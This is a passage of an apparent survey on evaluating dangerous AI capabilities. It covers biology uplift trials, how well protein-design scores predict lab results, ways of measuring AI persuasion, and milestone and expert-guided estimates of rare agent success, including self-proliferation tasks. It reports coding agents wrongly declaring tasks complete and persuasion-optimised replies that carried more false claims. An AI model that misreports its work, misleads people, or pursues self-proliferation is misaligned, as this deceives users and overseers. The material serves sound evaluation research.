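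The models were often wrong about that task. They gave incorrect sequences and recommended unsuitable materials, so the people using them submitted their first requests sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right things. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", Hindustan Times reported. An expert might have caught these errors. The UK AI Security Institute found a related weakness in its own computer-based tests, where models could find pieces of DNA sequence in databases but struggled to put them in the right order.

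People may also fail to get the best out of a model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often beat novices who could consult the same models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although they could have photographed their work and asked what was wrong. But neither the amount of text exchanged with the models nor the number of images predicted success at growing cells. The institute, by contrast, reports that novices in its internal laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with the model. Such correlations are hard to interpret, because people may ask more questions when they are keen or when they are stuck.

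The age of the models can't explain the gap between written and laboratory results, because Zhang and colleagues used models of the same generation and found a large benefit on written tasks. It does limit how far the trial's results apply to later models. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. More accurate models could help much more if wrong answers were the main obstacle, but they might change less if the obstacle was that beginners don't know what to ask, unless the models also learn to ask beginners questions.

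Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. Nobody in the trial searched for the best configuration. Participants had four hours of training and then used the models as they liked, without an agent program built for the work. A search couldn't have used the trial as its score, because eight weeks of work produced only one comparison between two conditions.

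### How well computed scores predict laboratory results

Harmless protein design offers far more data on how an easily computed score compares with a laboratory measurement. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target protein, which can make it useful as a medicine or diagnostic tool. Designers generate candidates on a computer and use software such as AlphaFold to predict how each one would fit against the target. The software also gives confidence scores for its predictions. In *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026), a design counts as a success on the computer if three of these scores pass fixed thresholds. Until somebody makes the protein, the same kinds of score can both serve as the reward in a search for better designs and determine whether the search succeeded.

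The usual measure of how well a score finds binders is average precision. Rank the designs from best to worst and go down the list. At each real binder, calculate the share of designs so far that are binders, then average those shares:

AP = (1/R) × Σ P(k),

where R is the number of binders, P(k) is the precision among the top k designs, and the sum runs over the ranks k at which a binder appears. If a list has two binders, in first and third place, then AP = (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. A random order gives an average precision close to the overall share of binders.

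The 2025 meta-analysis *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* compared more than 200 computed features across 3,766 designs that laboratories had tested against 15 targets. The best single score, which focuses on the surface where the two proteins meet, had 1.4 times the average precision of a commonly used older score from the same family of software. Performance varied by target.

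Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, used such scores in an automated search. Two Anthropic models researched each target, ran the design software and chose 30 designs per target. A campaign against a single target had 24 hours and a computing budget of $10,000, and one against 14 targets at once had 48 hours and $50,000. Two outside laboratories then made the proteins without knowing which model had designed them or how it had ranked them. Of 1,320 designs with usable results, 354 (27%) bound their targets. Shanehsazzadeh works for Anthropic, but the measurements are independent and the company published the result for each of these designs.

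The computed score had an average precision of 0.52, against 0.31 expected by chance. In the main campaigns, 49% of top-ranked designs bound, compared with 28% of all designs on the lists. These figures understate how useful the score was, because the search had already discarded designs that scored badly, and the remaining designs had similar scores. Seven other predictors that were not part of the campaigns' ranking score did slightly better on the same designs, with an average precision of 0.57.

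The score was much worse at predicting whether a whole task would fail. Only 4 of 210 designs bound to the three least successful targets, yet the median scores for those targets were 0.68 to 0.70, close to the median of 0.72 for a target to which 54 of 90 designs bound. An evaluator could have used the score to choose among designs for one target, but not to identify targets for which almost every design would fail. The score was also only weakly related to how tightly a binder held its target.

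Other projects had lower success rates. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) used computed scores to select designs against one target. Of the 89 designs tested, six bound moderately and three weakly. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* describes a competition with a harder test, in which proteins had to make engineered immune cells multiply in response to a target. Of the 12,000 designs, 707 (about 6%) did so, and teams' rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%. A filter based on features linked to success would have nearly doubled the success rate, but the organisers found those features after seeing the results.

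*Beyond Structure and Affinity* is more pessimistic, arguing that current scores do not reliably predict which designs will succeed. This is compatible with the figures above, because a score can be clearly better than chance and still be wrong about half the time, even about the design it ranks first.

This is hard to measure partly because laboratories mostly test designs that have already scored well, so the score's false negatives go unseen. *ProtDBench* (2026) used an older collection of designs that a laboratory had tested without first filtering them through AlphaFold. It found that the apparent success rate depends on which predictor checks the designs and how its scores are combined.

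Laboratory results also contain errors. Shanehsazzadeh's two laboratories agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both had measured, with a kappa of 0.71. This is higher than the 0.55 between the two human studies of vulnerable code, but the laboratories still disagreed on 136 designs. They used different methods, and some proteins didn't form properly in one of them. For one further target, neither laboratory got a usable result from any of the 120 designs. An evaluator who uses a single measurement per design as a gold label should expect some labels to be wrong.

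### A search with a laboratory in the loop

If the laboratory work is safe and robots can do it, a search can use real measurements instead of predictions. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to produce a harmless fluorescent protein more cheaply, using cell extract instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots prepared them, and instruments measured how much protein each had made by its glow. GPT-5 then used the results to plan the next round.

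Six rounds took six months, although the mixtures needed only around 20 hours to react. The cost estimates below cover only ingredients and assume that every mixture cost as much per litre as the previous record-holder's, and that each plate held 312 test reactions of 20 microlitres. Robots, staff and computing probably cost far more.

| Round | Plates | Estimated ingredients | What people changed |
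|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | $1,500 | Adjusted ingredient solutions to make dispensing more accurate |
| 2 | 32 | $330 | Gave GPT-5 the first round's results |
| 3 | 64 | $670 | Added ingredients, many at GPT-5's suggestion |
| 4 | 48 | $500 | Improved the DNA and cell extract; gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and the previous record-holder's paper |
| 5 | 62 | $650 | Kept a similar approach |
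| 6 | 128 | $1,300 | Introduced scoring with a rubric |

The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 different mixtures over the six rounds, while OpenAI reports more than 36,000.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, points out that the biggest jump came in the fourth round, when people had changed both the materials and what the model could read. People had also chosen the problem and set the limits of the search. But GPT-5 had suggested several useful ingredients before it saw the record-holder's paper, so it did more than recombine published results.

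Even these real measurements were a stand-in, because the robots tested mixtures in tiny wells, whereas the $422 figure came from small tubes. The tubes let in more oxygen and usually yield more protein. Among the six best mixtures, the one that was cheapest in tubes had produced the least protein in the wells, 0.29 grams per litre against 0.78 for the highest. The researchers found it because they retested a varied selection of promising mixtures in larger containers, partly by hand.

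## What stands in for human reactions in persuasion tasks

Persuasion succeeds when it leads someone to believe or do something they otherwise wouldn't, so testing it directly requires a human participant, preferably a new one for each configuration.

Researchers usually ask people how far they agree with a statement, let them read an argument or talk to a model, and then ask again. Some people change their answer for other reasons, such as inattention or a guess about what the researchers want. A control group that talks about something unrelated shows how much of this to expect:

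effect = mean agreement afterwards in the persuasion group − mean agreement afterwards in the control group.

If people rate their agreement from 0 to 100, the effect is measured in percentage points. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, and adjusting for each person's first answer removes some of the remaining noise.

### Opinions, actions and what remains months later

If an evaluator worries about votes or payments, even a real person's stated opinion is only a stand-in for what they will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested how well stated opinions predict action. They had models talk to UK adults about eight real petitions, which participants could then sign with their name and email address. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the persuasive conversations raised the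 share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two studies and by 19.7 in the second.

But the conditions that changed opinions most didn't get the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. A prompt to supply facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies at changing opinions but was the worst at getting signatures, so a search scored on opinions could easily have selected it.

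With so few conditions, these correlations are imprecise. A standard 95% interval around the 0.18 runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong link remains possible. The strategies also raised signing by similar amounts (16.2 to 23.7 points), which makes a link harder to detect. Still, there is reason to expect a weak link, because opinions moved mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did.

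*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) included donations of real money as an outcome. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, models changed opinions on UK policy more than any group of human persuaders, including elite debaters who had prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth, some participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had years of experience raising money for Save the Children. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

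A donation is better evidence than a stated opinion because it costs the participant money. But the sum was small, and the participants had only just received it. The canvassers also had to type their messages during the conversation rather than paste in prepared text, which may have slowed them down.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated their opinions, five to ten months after the conversation, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. When participants in the donation experiment received a new bonus after about four and a half months, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave. More of the effect remains over shorter periods. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025)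 found that 36% to 42% of it remained after one month. A search that ranks configurations by their immediate effect can't identify which ones produce lasting change, and measuring that takes months.

### What one more measurement costs

Participants in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour, and the opinion conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, so one conversation costs roughly £2.80 in participant time. That is much less than a four-hour expert review costs, but people differ so much that one conversation reveals almost nothing about a configuration. When the researchers compared coached debaters with a model limited to human speed and message length, the estimate from 2,477 conversations was still uncertain by about 1.65 points either way. Narrowing that to half a point would take about eleven times as many conversations, or some 27,000, and cost around £76,000 for a single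 comparison. A search may need hundreds of comparisons.

Participants also have to consent, and ethics committees limit what researchers may try to persuade them of. Committees would allow researchers to promote a petition for democratic reform, but not to talk someone into a crime. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* avoids the problem by measuring whether models try to persuade, which requires no human subjects. The attempt rate shows how willing a model is to persuade people, but not how persuasive it would be.

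The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the 2026 experiments, doesn't let researchers share most of the transcripts, both because they contain personal data and because someone could use transcripts labelled with their outcomes to train a more persuasive model. Evaluators therefore can't easily pool their human data to build a better automatic score.

### Asking a model to rate an argument

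The cheapest stand-in for human reactions is a language model that reads an argument and rates how persuasive it is. Anthropic tried this in 2024 and found that the ratings did not correlate well with human judgements. Anthropic suggested that models may favour their own arguments or agree too readily with whatever they read.

*Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic* raises a simpler possibility. Only three people had rated each argument, and they may not have agreed with one another. Noise in either set of scores lowers the correlation between them:

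observed correlation = true correlation × √(r_a × r_b),

where r_a and r_b are the reliabilities of the two scores, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for none. If the average of three people's ratings had a reliability of 0.3 (an invented figure), even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.55.

Later results depend on what researchers asked the judge to predict. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared a GPT-4o judge with 211 human verdicts on written rationales and found 77% agreement, with a kappa of 0.62. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) set a harder task. Models had to judge whether a reply in an online discussion had changed the view of the person who started the thread, and their answers were compared with what that person had said. Kappa was between 0.079 and 0.178, barely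 better than chance.

A judge can therefore be fairly good at picking the text that people call more persuasive but poor at predicting whether that text will change someone's mind. Chen and colleagues also found that models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A search guided by such a judge would probably favour arguments full of credentials and citations, whether or not they persuade people.

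### Letting a model play the listener

Evaluators can also have a second model play the person to be persuaded. They give it the argument to read or have it hold a conversation, and record its stated opinion before and after. This method costs little and requires no consent, and evaluators can reset the model to its original opinion for the next test.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated listeners with real people one to one. 391 UK participants gave their opinions on three topics, such as a universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. Six models then predicted each participant's final opinion from their profile, starting opinion and the comments. Five of the six showed no systematic bias in either direction, but the models' average error for an individual ranged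 from 0.64 to 0.90 on a five-point scale. The models predicted changes of opinion more often than people made them, but the predicted changes were smaller. When the models also had to guess the starting opinion from the profile, their predictions failed altogether.

None of the models could rank the comments by how convincing people found them, and a search needs a correct ranking even if it can tolerate errors in the predicted amount of persuasion. The participants disagreed widely, with some ranking a comment first that others ranked last, while the models were much more consistent. A search against a simulated listener would therefore show clear differences between arguments where a real audience is divided.

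Conversations add another difficulty, because people don't change their minds at a steady rate. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked participants for their opinion after every message. About half barely changed their opinion, while the rest shifted early and then drifted partly back. Ordinary simulated listeners did not reproduce these patterns, so the researchers built one that stores its beliefs as a network of linked probabilities and updates them after each message. A naive persuader moved the ordinary listener somewhat toward its position but moved the new one slightly away from it. The choice of listener also changed which frontier models ranked as the best persuaders.

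Part of the evidence for the new listener comes from another stand-in, a model-based judge. It scored the new listener's behaviour 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and about 65 for the ordinary listener. A high score from a model is weaker evidence than a match with what people did.

*ToMAP (2025)* trained a persuader against a simulated listener. To validate the listener, human experts read 100 conversations and inferred its final opinion from what it had written. Their answers matched the opinion it reported with a kappa of 0.725. So the listener's words fit its stated opinion, but the test didn't measure whether a person would have been persuaded. If the persuader had learned to exploit some quirk of the listener, the conversations would still have passed the test.

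### Nine automated tests of the same models

Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models, with the same simulated listener and judge wherever a test needed them. The tests included arguing for a subjective claim, rewriting a text to be more persuasive, and playing a con artist who asks for money. Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

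The researchers measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation among the eight tests that gave stable results was 0.25. Most of this agreement came from the tests ranking the smallest models low. Among the five frontier models, the average correlation was 0.00. Noise explains little of the disagreement, because the eight tests had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99. Correcting for noise with the formula above raised the overall average only from 0.25 to 0.29.

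Refusals explain some of the rest, because the researchers scored a refusal as zero and several of the most capable models refused to manipulate. In one test, models had to write paragraphs supporting false claims, and GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of them. When it argued as instructed, it convinced the simulated listener 91% of the time, against a median of 63% for all models. It may have agreed to argue mainly for the easier claims. The combined score would make a capable model that often refuses look like a poor persuader, although an attacker may be able to get around the refusals.

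The study compared different models, whereas a search often compares configurations of the same model. The tests might agree better on configurations of one model, but that isn't a safe assumption.

### Selecting replies with a trained predictor

The stand-in with the best evidence is a predictor trained on human data. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. They used 56,283 conversations from the first of three studies to train a version of GPT-4o to predict from the conversation so far how much a person's opinion would shift.

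In later conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In a seven-turn conversation with one participant, the predictor would score at least 84 replies. The researchers then measured the participants' opinions, so the final result didn't depend on the predictor's scores.

On two open-weight Llama models, selecting replies this way increased the persuasive effect by an average of 2.32 percentage points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

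The gain was much smaller for commercial models, with no detectable difference in the second study (−0.08 points) and an increase of 0.80 points in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves less variation to select from. The system chose only among replies to the same prompt, and a search that also varied the prompts might gain more.

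Real people were more persuaded by the replies the predictor selected, as its builders intended. But for the Llama models, those replies were also less accurate. The number of factual claims rose by 1.15 per conversation, and the share that were accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. The predictor scored only opinion change, so its scores did not reveal the drop in accuracy. The researchers found it by also checking 466,769 claims, using a model with web search whose ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

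The estimated loss of accuracy was larger when the most persuasive choices of model, prompt, training and personalization were combined. The estimated effect on opinions was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. The number of claims per conversation rose from 5.6 to 22.1, and the share that were inaccurate rose from 16.0% to 29.7%.

These configurations may be persuasive for reasons other than their false claims. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't persuade significantly more people. The inaccuracy could be a by-product of including more claims. If so, a search that also scored accuracy might find configurations that are nearly as persuasive, though nobody tested this.

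In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Asking participants would therefore not have revealed the inaccuracy. Even the full human check of persuasion does not detect it, so an evaluator has to measure accuracy separately.

Such a score leaves out logical strength as well as accuracy. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) compared people's ratings of UK political debates with the verdicts of a program that decided the logical winner under formal rules. All nine model set-ups took top positions in the ratings but ranked substantially lower under the rules.

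### Checkability in the three domains

The table compares the real check in each domain. The last column shows how much a search may rely on its score in that domain.

| | Cyber | Biology | Persuasion | How hard a search may lean on its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and speed | Seconds and almost no money for a flag, but hours of expert work for a new vulnerability | Weeks of laboratory work, and eight weeks for a single comparison in the novice trial | Minutes per person, but thousands of people to separate similar configurations | A search can check every run for a flag. Elsewhere it must rely on a stand-in for most runs and keep the real check for a few |
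| Repeatability | Very good on a fresh copy of a machine, poor on a live system | Fairly good for measurements of harmless samples, poor for novices, who learn as they go | Poor, because people differ and their views change | A high score on a fresh copy is easy to confirm. With people, a high score from a small group may be luck and needs a new group |
| Conclusiveness | A correct flag proves access, but not stealth or severity | A measurement proves that a protein binds, while a good written protocol doesn't prove that a beginner could follow it | A changed opinion is weak evidence of later action | A search may lean hard on a flag if access is the whole question. It should lean lightly on written protocols and stated opinions |
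| Harm from the real check | None on a private copy, but possibly serious on a live system | Unacceptable for a dangerous pathogen | Small for a petition, unacceptable for fraud or incitement to crime | The most dangerous outcomes allow no real check, so a high score there is a reason to investigate and not a confirmed success |
| Degrees of success | A flag is all or nothing | Yield and binding strength vary by degree, but a novice either finishes a task or doesn't | Opinions move by degrees, but often by less than the noise | Where every run fails, the score can't guide the search at all. Where scores vary by degree, the search should ignore differences smaller than the measurement error |

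## Estimating rare success from milestones

If an agent fails a hard task in each of 100 runs, its success rate might be one in 200 or one in a billion. A search that compares two such configurations cannot tell which has the higher success rate, because both score zero. More runs would help, but many are needed. An agent with success rate p takes 1/p runs on average to succeed once, and showing with 95% confidence that p is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a success.

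*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) includes tests of self-proliferation, in which an agent has to do things like set up its own infrastructure or acquire resources. When no complete run succeeded, the researchers estimated the success rate from parts of the task. If the agent also failed at one of the parts, an expert helped it, and they calculated a success rate from the amount of help.

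### Splitting the task

The milestone method has four steps.

1. List the intermediate results that the task requires, in order.
2. For each one, build a prepared state, which is a starting point set up as if the agent had already reached all the earlier milestones.
3. Run the agent several times from each prepared state and record how often it reaches the next milestone.
4. Multiply these success rates.

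One DeepMind task was to set up a Bitcoin wallet. The agent had to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. To test the last step, the evaluator used a human-written solution for the earlier steps and started the agent as if the wallet already existed.

The multiplication follows from the definition of conditional probability. If M_1 and M_2 are the first two milestones, then P(M_1 and M_2) = P(M_1) × P(M_2 | M_1), where the last term is the chance of reaching the second milestone once the agent has reached the first. Repeating this for n milestones gives

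P(all milestones) = P(M_1) × P(M_2 | M_1) × … × P(M_n | M_1, …, M_(n−1)).

With rates of 20%, 10% and 5%, the product is 0.1%. The formula holds for any list of events, but the left side is the task's success rate only if no run can succeed without reaching every milestone in order. If there are other ways to succeed, then

P(success) = P(all milestones in order) + P(success in some other way),

and the method leaves out the second term entirely. It also needs prepared states that resemble the ones an agent would reach by itself, since otherwise step 3 measures the wrong conditional probabilities.

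### Why multiplying lowers the variance

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) treats both DeepMind methods as Monte Carlo estimators, which estimate a probability from random trials. Such an estimate can be wrong because of variance, which is scatter between repetitions, or bias, which is an average error that running more trials does not remove.

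Suppose the evaluator makes N runs at each milestone, and the true success rates are p_1, …, p_n with product p. To a first approximation, the variance of the product is

(p² / N) × [(1/p_1 − 1) + … + (1/p_n − 1)],

while N runs of the complete task give an estimate with variance

(p² / N) × (1/p − 1).

The two brackets can be compared by writing each 1/p_i as 1 + a_i, where a_i is zero or more. The first bracket is the sum of the a_i. The second is (1 + a_1) × … × (1 + a_n) − 1, which expands to the same sum plus terms that are never negative. The milestone estimate therefore never has the higher variance. The exact variance of the product contains extra terms, but the conclusion holds with them included.

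When success is rare, milestones give a much more precise estimate than complete runs. If a task has four milestones with a 10% success rate each, the probability p of completing it is one in 10,000, or 0.01%. With 100 runs per milestone, the estimate of p has a standard deviation of 0.0064 percentage points. With 100 complete runs, the standard deviation is 0.1 percentage points, ten times p itself, and the evaluator has a 99% chance of seeing no successes.

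That comparison is between 400 short runs and 100 complete ones. If every complete run stopped at its first missed milestone, about 360 of them would use the same resources as the 400 short runs. The milestone estimate would still have about one sixty-seventh the variance of the estimate from those 360 runs.

Engineers have long used the same idea to estimate how often reliable systems fail, under the names multilevel splitting and subset simulation. Walter (2014), in *Moving Particles*, shows that in the ideal case, the number of samples needed to produce one rare event of probability p grows with the logarithm of 1/p. An event with a probability of one in ten billion then takes about 23 samples on average, compared with ten billion for plain sampling. This reduction depends on having suitable intermediate states, which *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event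 probabilities* (2016) describes as gateways to the rare event that the system visits much more often than the event itself. A simulated machine may be built in a way that guarantees such gateways, but an agent with a command line and an internet connection may reach the rare event without passing through them.

### Letting an expert choose the next action

The product is zero if the agent never reaches one of the milestones, and the evaluator is back where they started. For these cases Phuong and colleagues used a method called expert best-of-N. At each step the model proposes N possible actions, and a program sorts them by the probability the model assigns to each. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to make progress. The agent carries it out, and the process repeats until the task is done or the run fails. (Here a person does the selecting, so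 the errors differ from those of a search that selects by an automatic score.)

If the expert picks the action in position i, the method charges log2(i(i + 1)) bits of help. A bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin, so b bits correspond to a probability of 1/2^b. The estimated chance that the agent would have taken the step unaided is therefore 1/(i(i + 1)), and the estimate for the whole task is the product over all steps:

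P(success) ≈ 1/(i_1(i_1 + 1)) × 1/(i_2(i_2 + 1)) × …

The first position counts as 1/2, the second as 1/6 and the third as 1/12. If an expert picks positions 1, 1, 3 and 2 in a four-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or one in 288. The formula is somewhat appealing as a prior, since its values fall as i rises and add up to 1 over an infinite list. But it reflects how well the model does at a step only through the position of the chosen action.

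### How the estimates compared with actual success rates

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks that agents could complete often enough for the researchers to measure the success rate directly. Several came from GAIA, the general-assistant benchmark, and they involved running code, using a terminal and solving logic or mathematics problems. The researchers chose tasks in which each part depended on the one before, which should suit the milestone method. The agents used GPT-4o or, on some easier tasks, GPT-3.5-turbo.

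They made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 runs per milestone. They drew the prepared states at random from the agent's own successful runs at the previous milestone. Under strict grading, a complete run counted only if the agent had submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. They also graded the complete runs on the final answer alone. For the expert method, they made three guided runs per task, with 16 proposed actions at each step.

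| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Complete runs, strict grading | Complete runs, final answer only | Expert-guided estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 36.4% (45.2%) | 30% | 40% | 5.0% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6% (23.2%) | 20% | 25% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6% (75.3%) | 72% | 76% | 13.8% |
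| Secret santa | 3 | 31.7% (39.8%) | 38% | 48% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2% (47.7%) | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 2 | 76.9% (84.4%) | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8% (32.8%) | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6% (64.9%) | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Double then double | 8 | 95.2% (96.6%) | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

The milestone method did well under strict grading, where only the agent-script task had a success rate outside the estimate's 97.5% interval. But evaluators usually care whether the agent completed the task, and when only the final answer counted, seven of the ten success rates were above the interval. Two of the seven (marathon pace and the Collatz sequence) were less than two percentage points above it, which could easily be noise in the 100 complete runs. The gaps for freon volume and the scavenger hunt were about 35 and 40 points.

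For most of the tasks, the estimate was too low by less than a factor of two, which may seem minor when the aim is to tell one in a thousand from one in a million. The exception was the agent-script task, where the estimate was 0.1% but the agent found the right final answer in 3% of runs. This was also the only task on which success was rare. The other nine had success rates of at least 25%, which can be measured without milestones. The experiment clearly shows that the method can be biased downward, but it gives only one example of how large the bias is when success is rare, which is the case the method was designed for.

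The expert-guided estimates were far too low on every task and had little relation to the actual rates. On the simplest task, submitting the number 1 and then doubling it repeatedly, the agent succeeded in 96% of runs, but the estimate was 0.4%. The estimates were low even though the researchers left failed expert-guided runs out of the average, which should have raised them.

### Why the estimates were too low

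The milestone method counts only runs that follow the evaluator's list. In the freon task, 91 of the 100 complete runs ended with the right answer, but only 58 of those passed the strict grading. The other 33 succeeded in a way the list didn't allow. Sometimes the order of steps is arbitrary, as when an agent debugging a large program can start with any of several faults. In another DeepMind task, the agent could have installed software before signing up for an online service, although the list put the sign-up first. An agent may also work out a step internally and never submit the intermediate result.

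Extra runs don't help with this problem. They narrow the interval around the probability of following the list, so the evaluator becomes more confident in a number that may be far below the true success rate.

The same bias can mislead a search by changing the ranking. An agent program that makes the model more inventive may lead it away from the listed route and so score lower. Among the ten tasks, the milestone estimates put the Collatz task (67%) above the freon task (56%), but the final answers reverse that order, with freon at 91% and Collatz at 76%. These are different tasks, not configurations of one agent, but a search would have the same trouble comparing two configurations that differed in how often they left the listed route.

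The prepared state is a second source of error. The agent-script estimate was too low even under strict grading, when the route couldn't be the reason. Only seven of the 100 runs had passed the first milestone, with poor solutions that still met the check, so the agent started the second milestone from a bad position. When the researchers replaced these solutions with a human-written one, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, well above the true rate of 1%.

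Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, measured how much the starting state matters for more recent coding agents. Five agents attempted the same requests with the same hidden tests, both from a clean copy of the files or machine and from the state an earlier agent had left behind when it wrongly declared the task complete. Success was 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower from the inherited state on a benchmark of code repositories, and 20.6 to 34.9 points lower on a benchmark of whole machines. The agents' ranking on the repository benchmark also reversed. The agents tended to accept the inherited work as it was. In 59% to 88% of the failed runs on code repositories, exactly the same tests were failing at the end as at the start.

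These starting points contained hidden mistakes, which a good prepared state should not, so the drop doesn't measure the bias of the milestone method. The drop is more relevant when the milestone check misses errors, because an evaluator who reuses agent work that passed the check may also be reusing its errors.

A human-written state has the opposite problem of being too good. It may also leave out context the agent would have learned on the way, such as which commands had already failed or why a file has a certain name.

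The expert method has its own flaw, which is the value it assigns to each choice. When an expert picks the actions, good actions occur more often than they would in an ordinary run, and the estimate has to correct for this. Statisticians call the general technique importance sampling. They draw samples from an altered distribution q that produces the event more often, and multiply each result by the re-weighting factor

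w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

where p(x) is the probability of x in the original distribution. Suppose a share s of the model's possible actions would make progress, and the expert always picks one of those without favouring any in particular. Each good action is then 1/s times as likely as before, so the correct factor is s.

At an easy step, s, the share of the model's actions that are good, is close to 1, but the factor in expert best-of-N can't exceed 1/2. If s is 95% at each of ten steps, the agent would complete all ten about 60% of the time, but the method's estimate would be at most 1 in 1,024. The 0.4% estimate for the doubling task matches the 1/2^8 that eight first choices in a row would give.

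A different formula for converting bits into probabilities wouldn't solve this. An evaluator could add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing a line of text, and each would require at least one more bit while barely changing the success rate. With enough of these steps, the easy task would need as many bits as a hard one, so any formula would give both tasks the same probability despite their very different success rates.

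The same researchers also tried estimating s directly, by having the expert count how many of the sampled actions would make progress. The estimates were closer on nine of the ten tasks, but the estimate for the freon task was still only 24%. This method also takes more work, because the expert has to judge every proposal and not just the first good one.

Even the correct factor can't account for routes that the expert never picks. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls the general problem under-coverage. If the altered distribution rarely produces outcomes that matter in the original one, their weights become very large and the estimate becomes unstable. An expert who doesn't recognise an unusual approach as progress will exclude it entirely, and the estimate will be too low for the same reason as with milestones.

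Højmark and colleagues recommend drawing on the wider literature on rare events. Parulekar and Liu have since applied multilevel splitting to small language models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). They estimated how often a given word or word fragment would be the model's top choice when the probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method needs no list of milestones because it sets its levels from a continuous score, repeatedly discarding the lowest-scoring samples. Using it on an agent would require a continuous measure of progress through a task, which is hard to find.

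Their comparison is still useful because it separates overestimates from underestimates. The new method usually scored better when the two counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, an older method that tended to overestimate could score better. Underestimating is usually the worse mistake in a test for dangerous capabilities, and both DeepMind methods underestimate.

### What repeated attempts do to the risk

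All the estimates so far concern a single run, but an attacker can usually try again. The risk then depends on whether a failure destroys the progress already made. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for a task with k milestones. The agent has B attempts in total, each of which is one try at one milestone. Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same small probability p.

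If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs k successes in a row. Such a row can start at roughly B different points and has probability p^k at each, so the chance of completing the task is about

B p^k.

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs k successes anywhere among the B attempts. There are about B^k/k! ways to choose which attempts succeed, where k! is 1 × 2 × … × k, so the chance is about

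(Bp)^k / k!.

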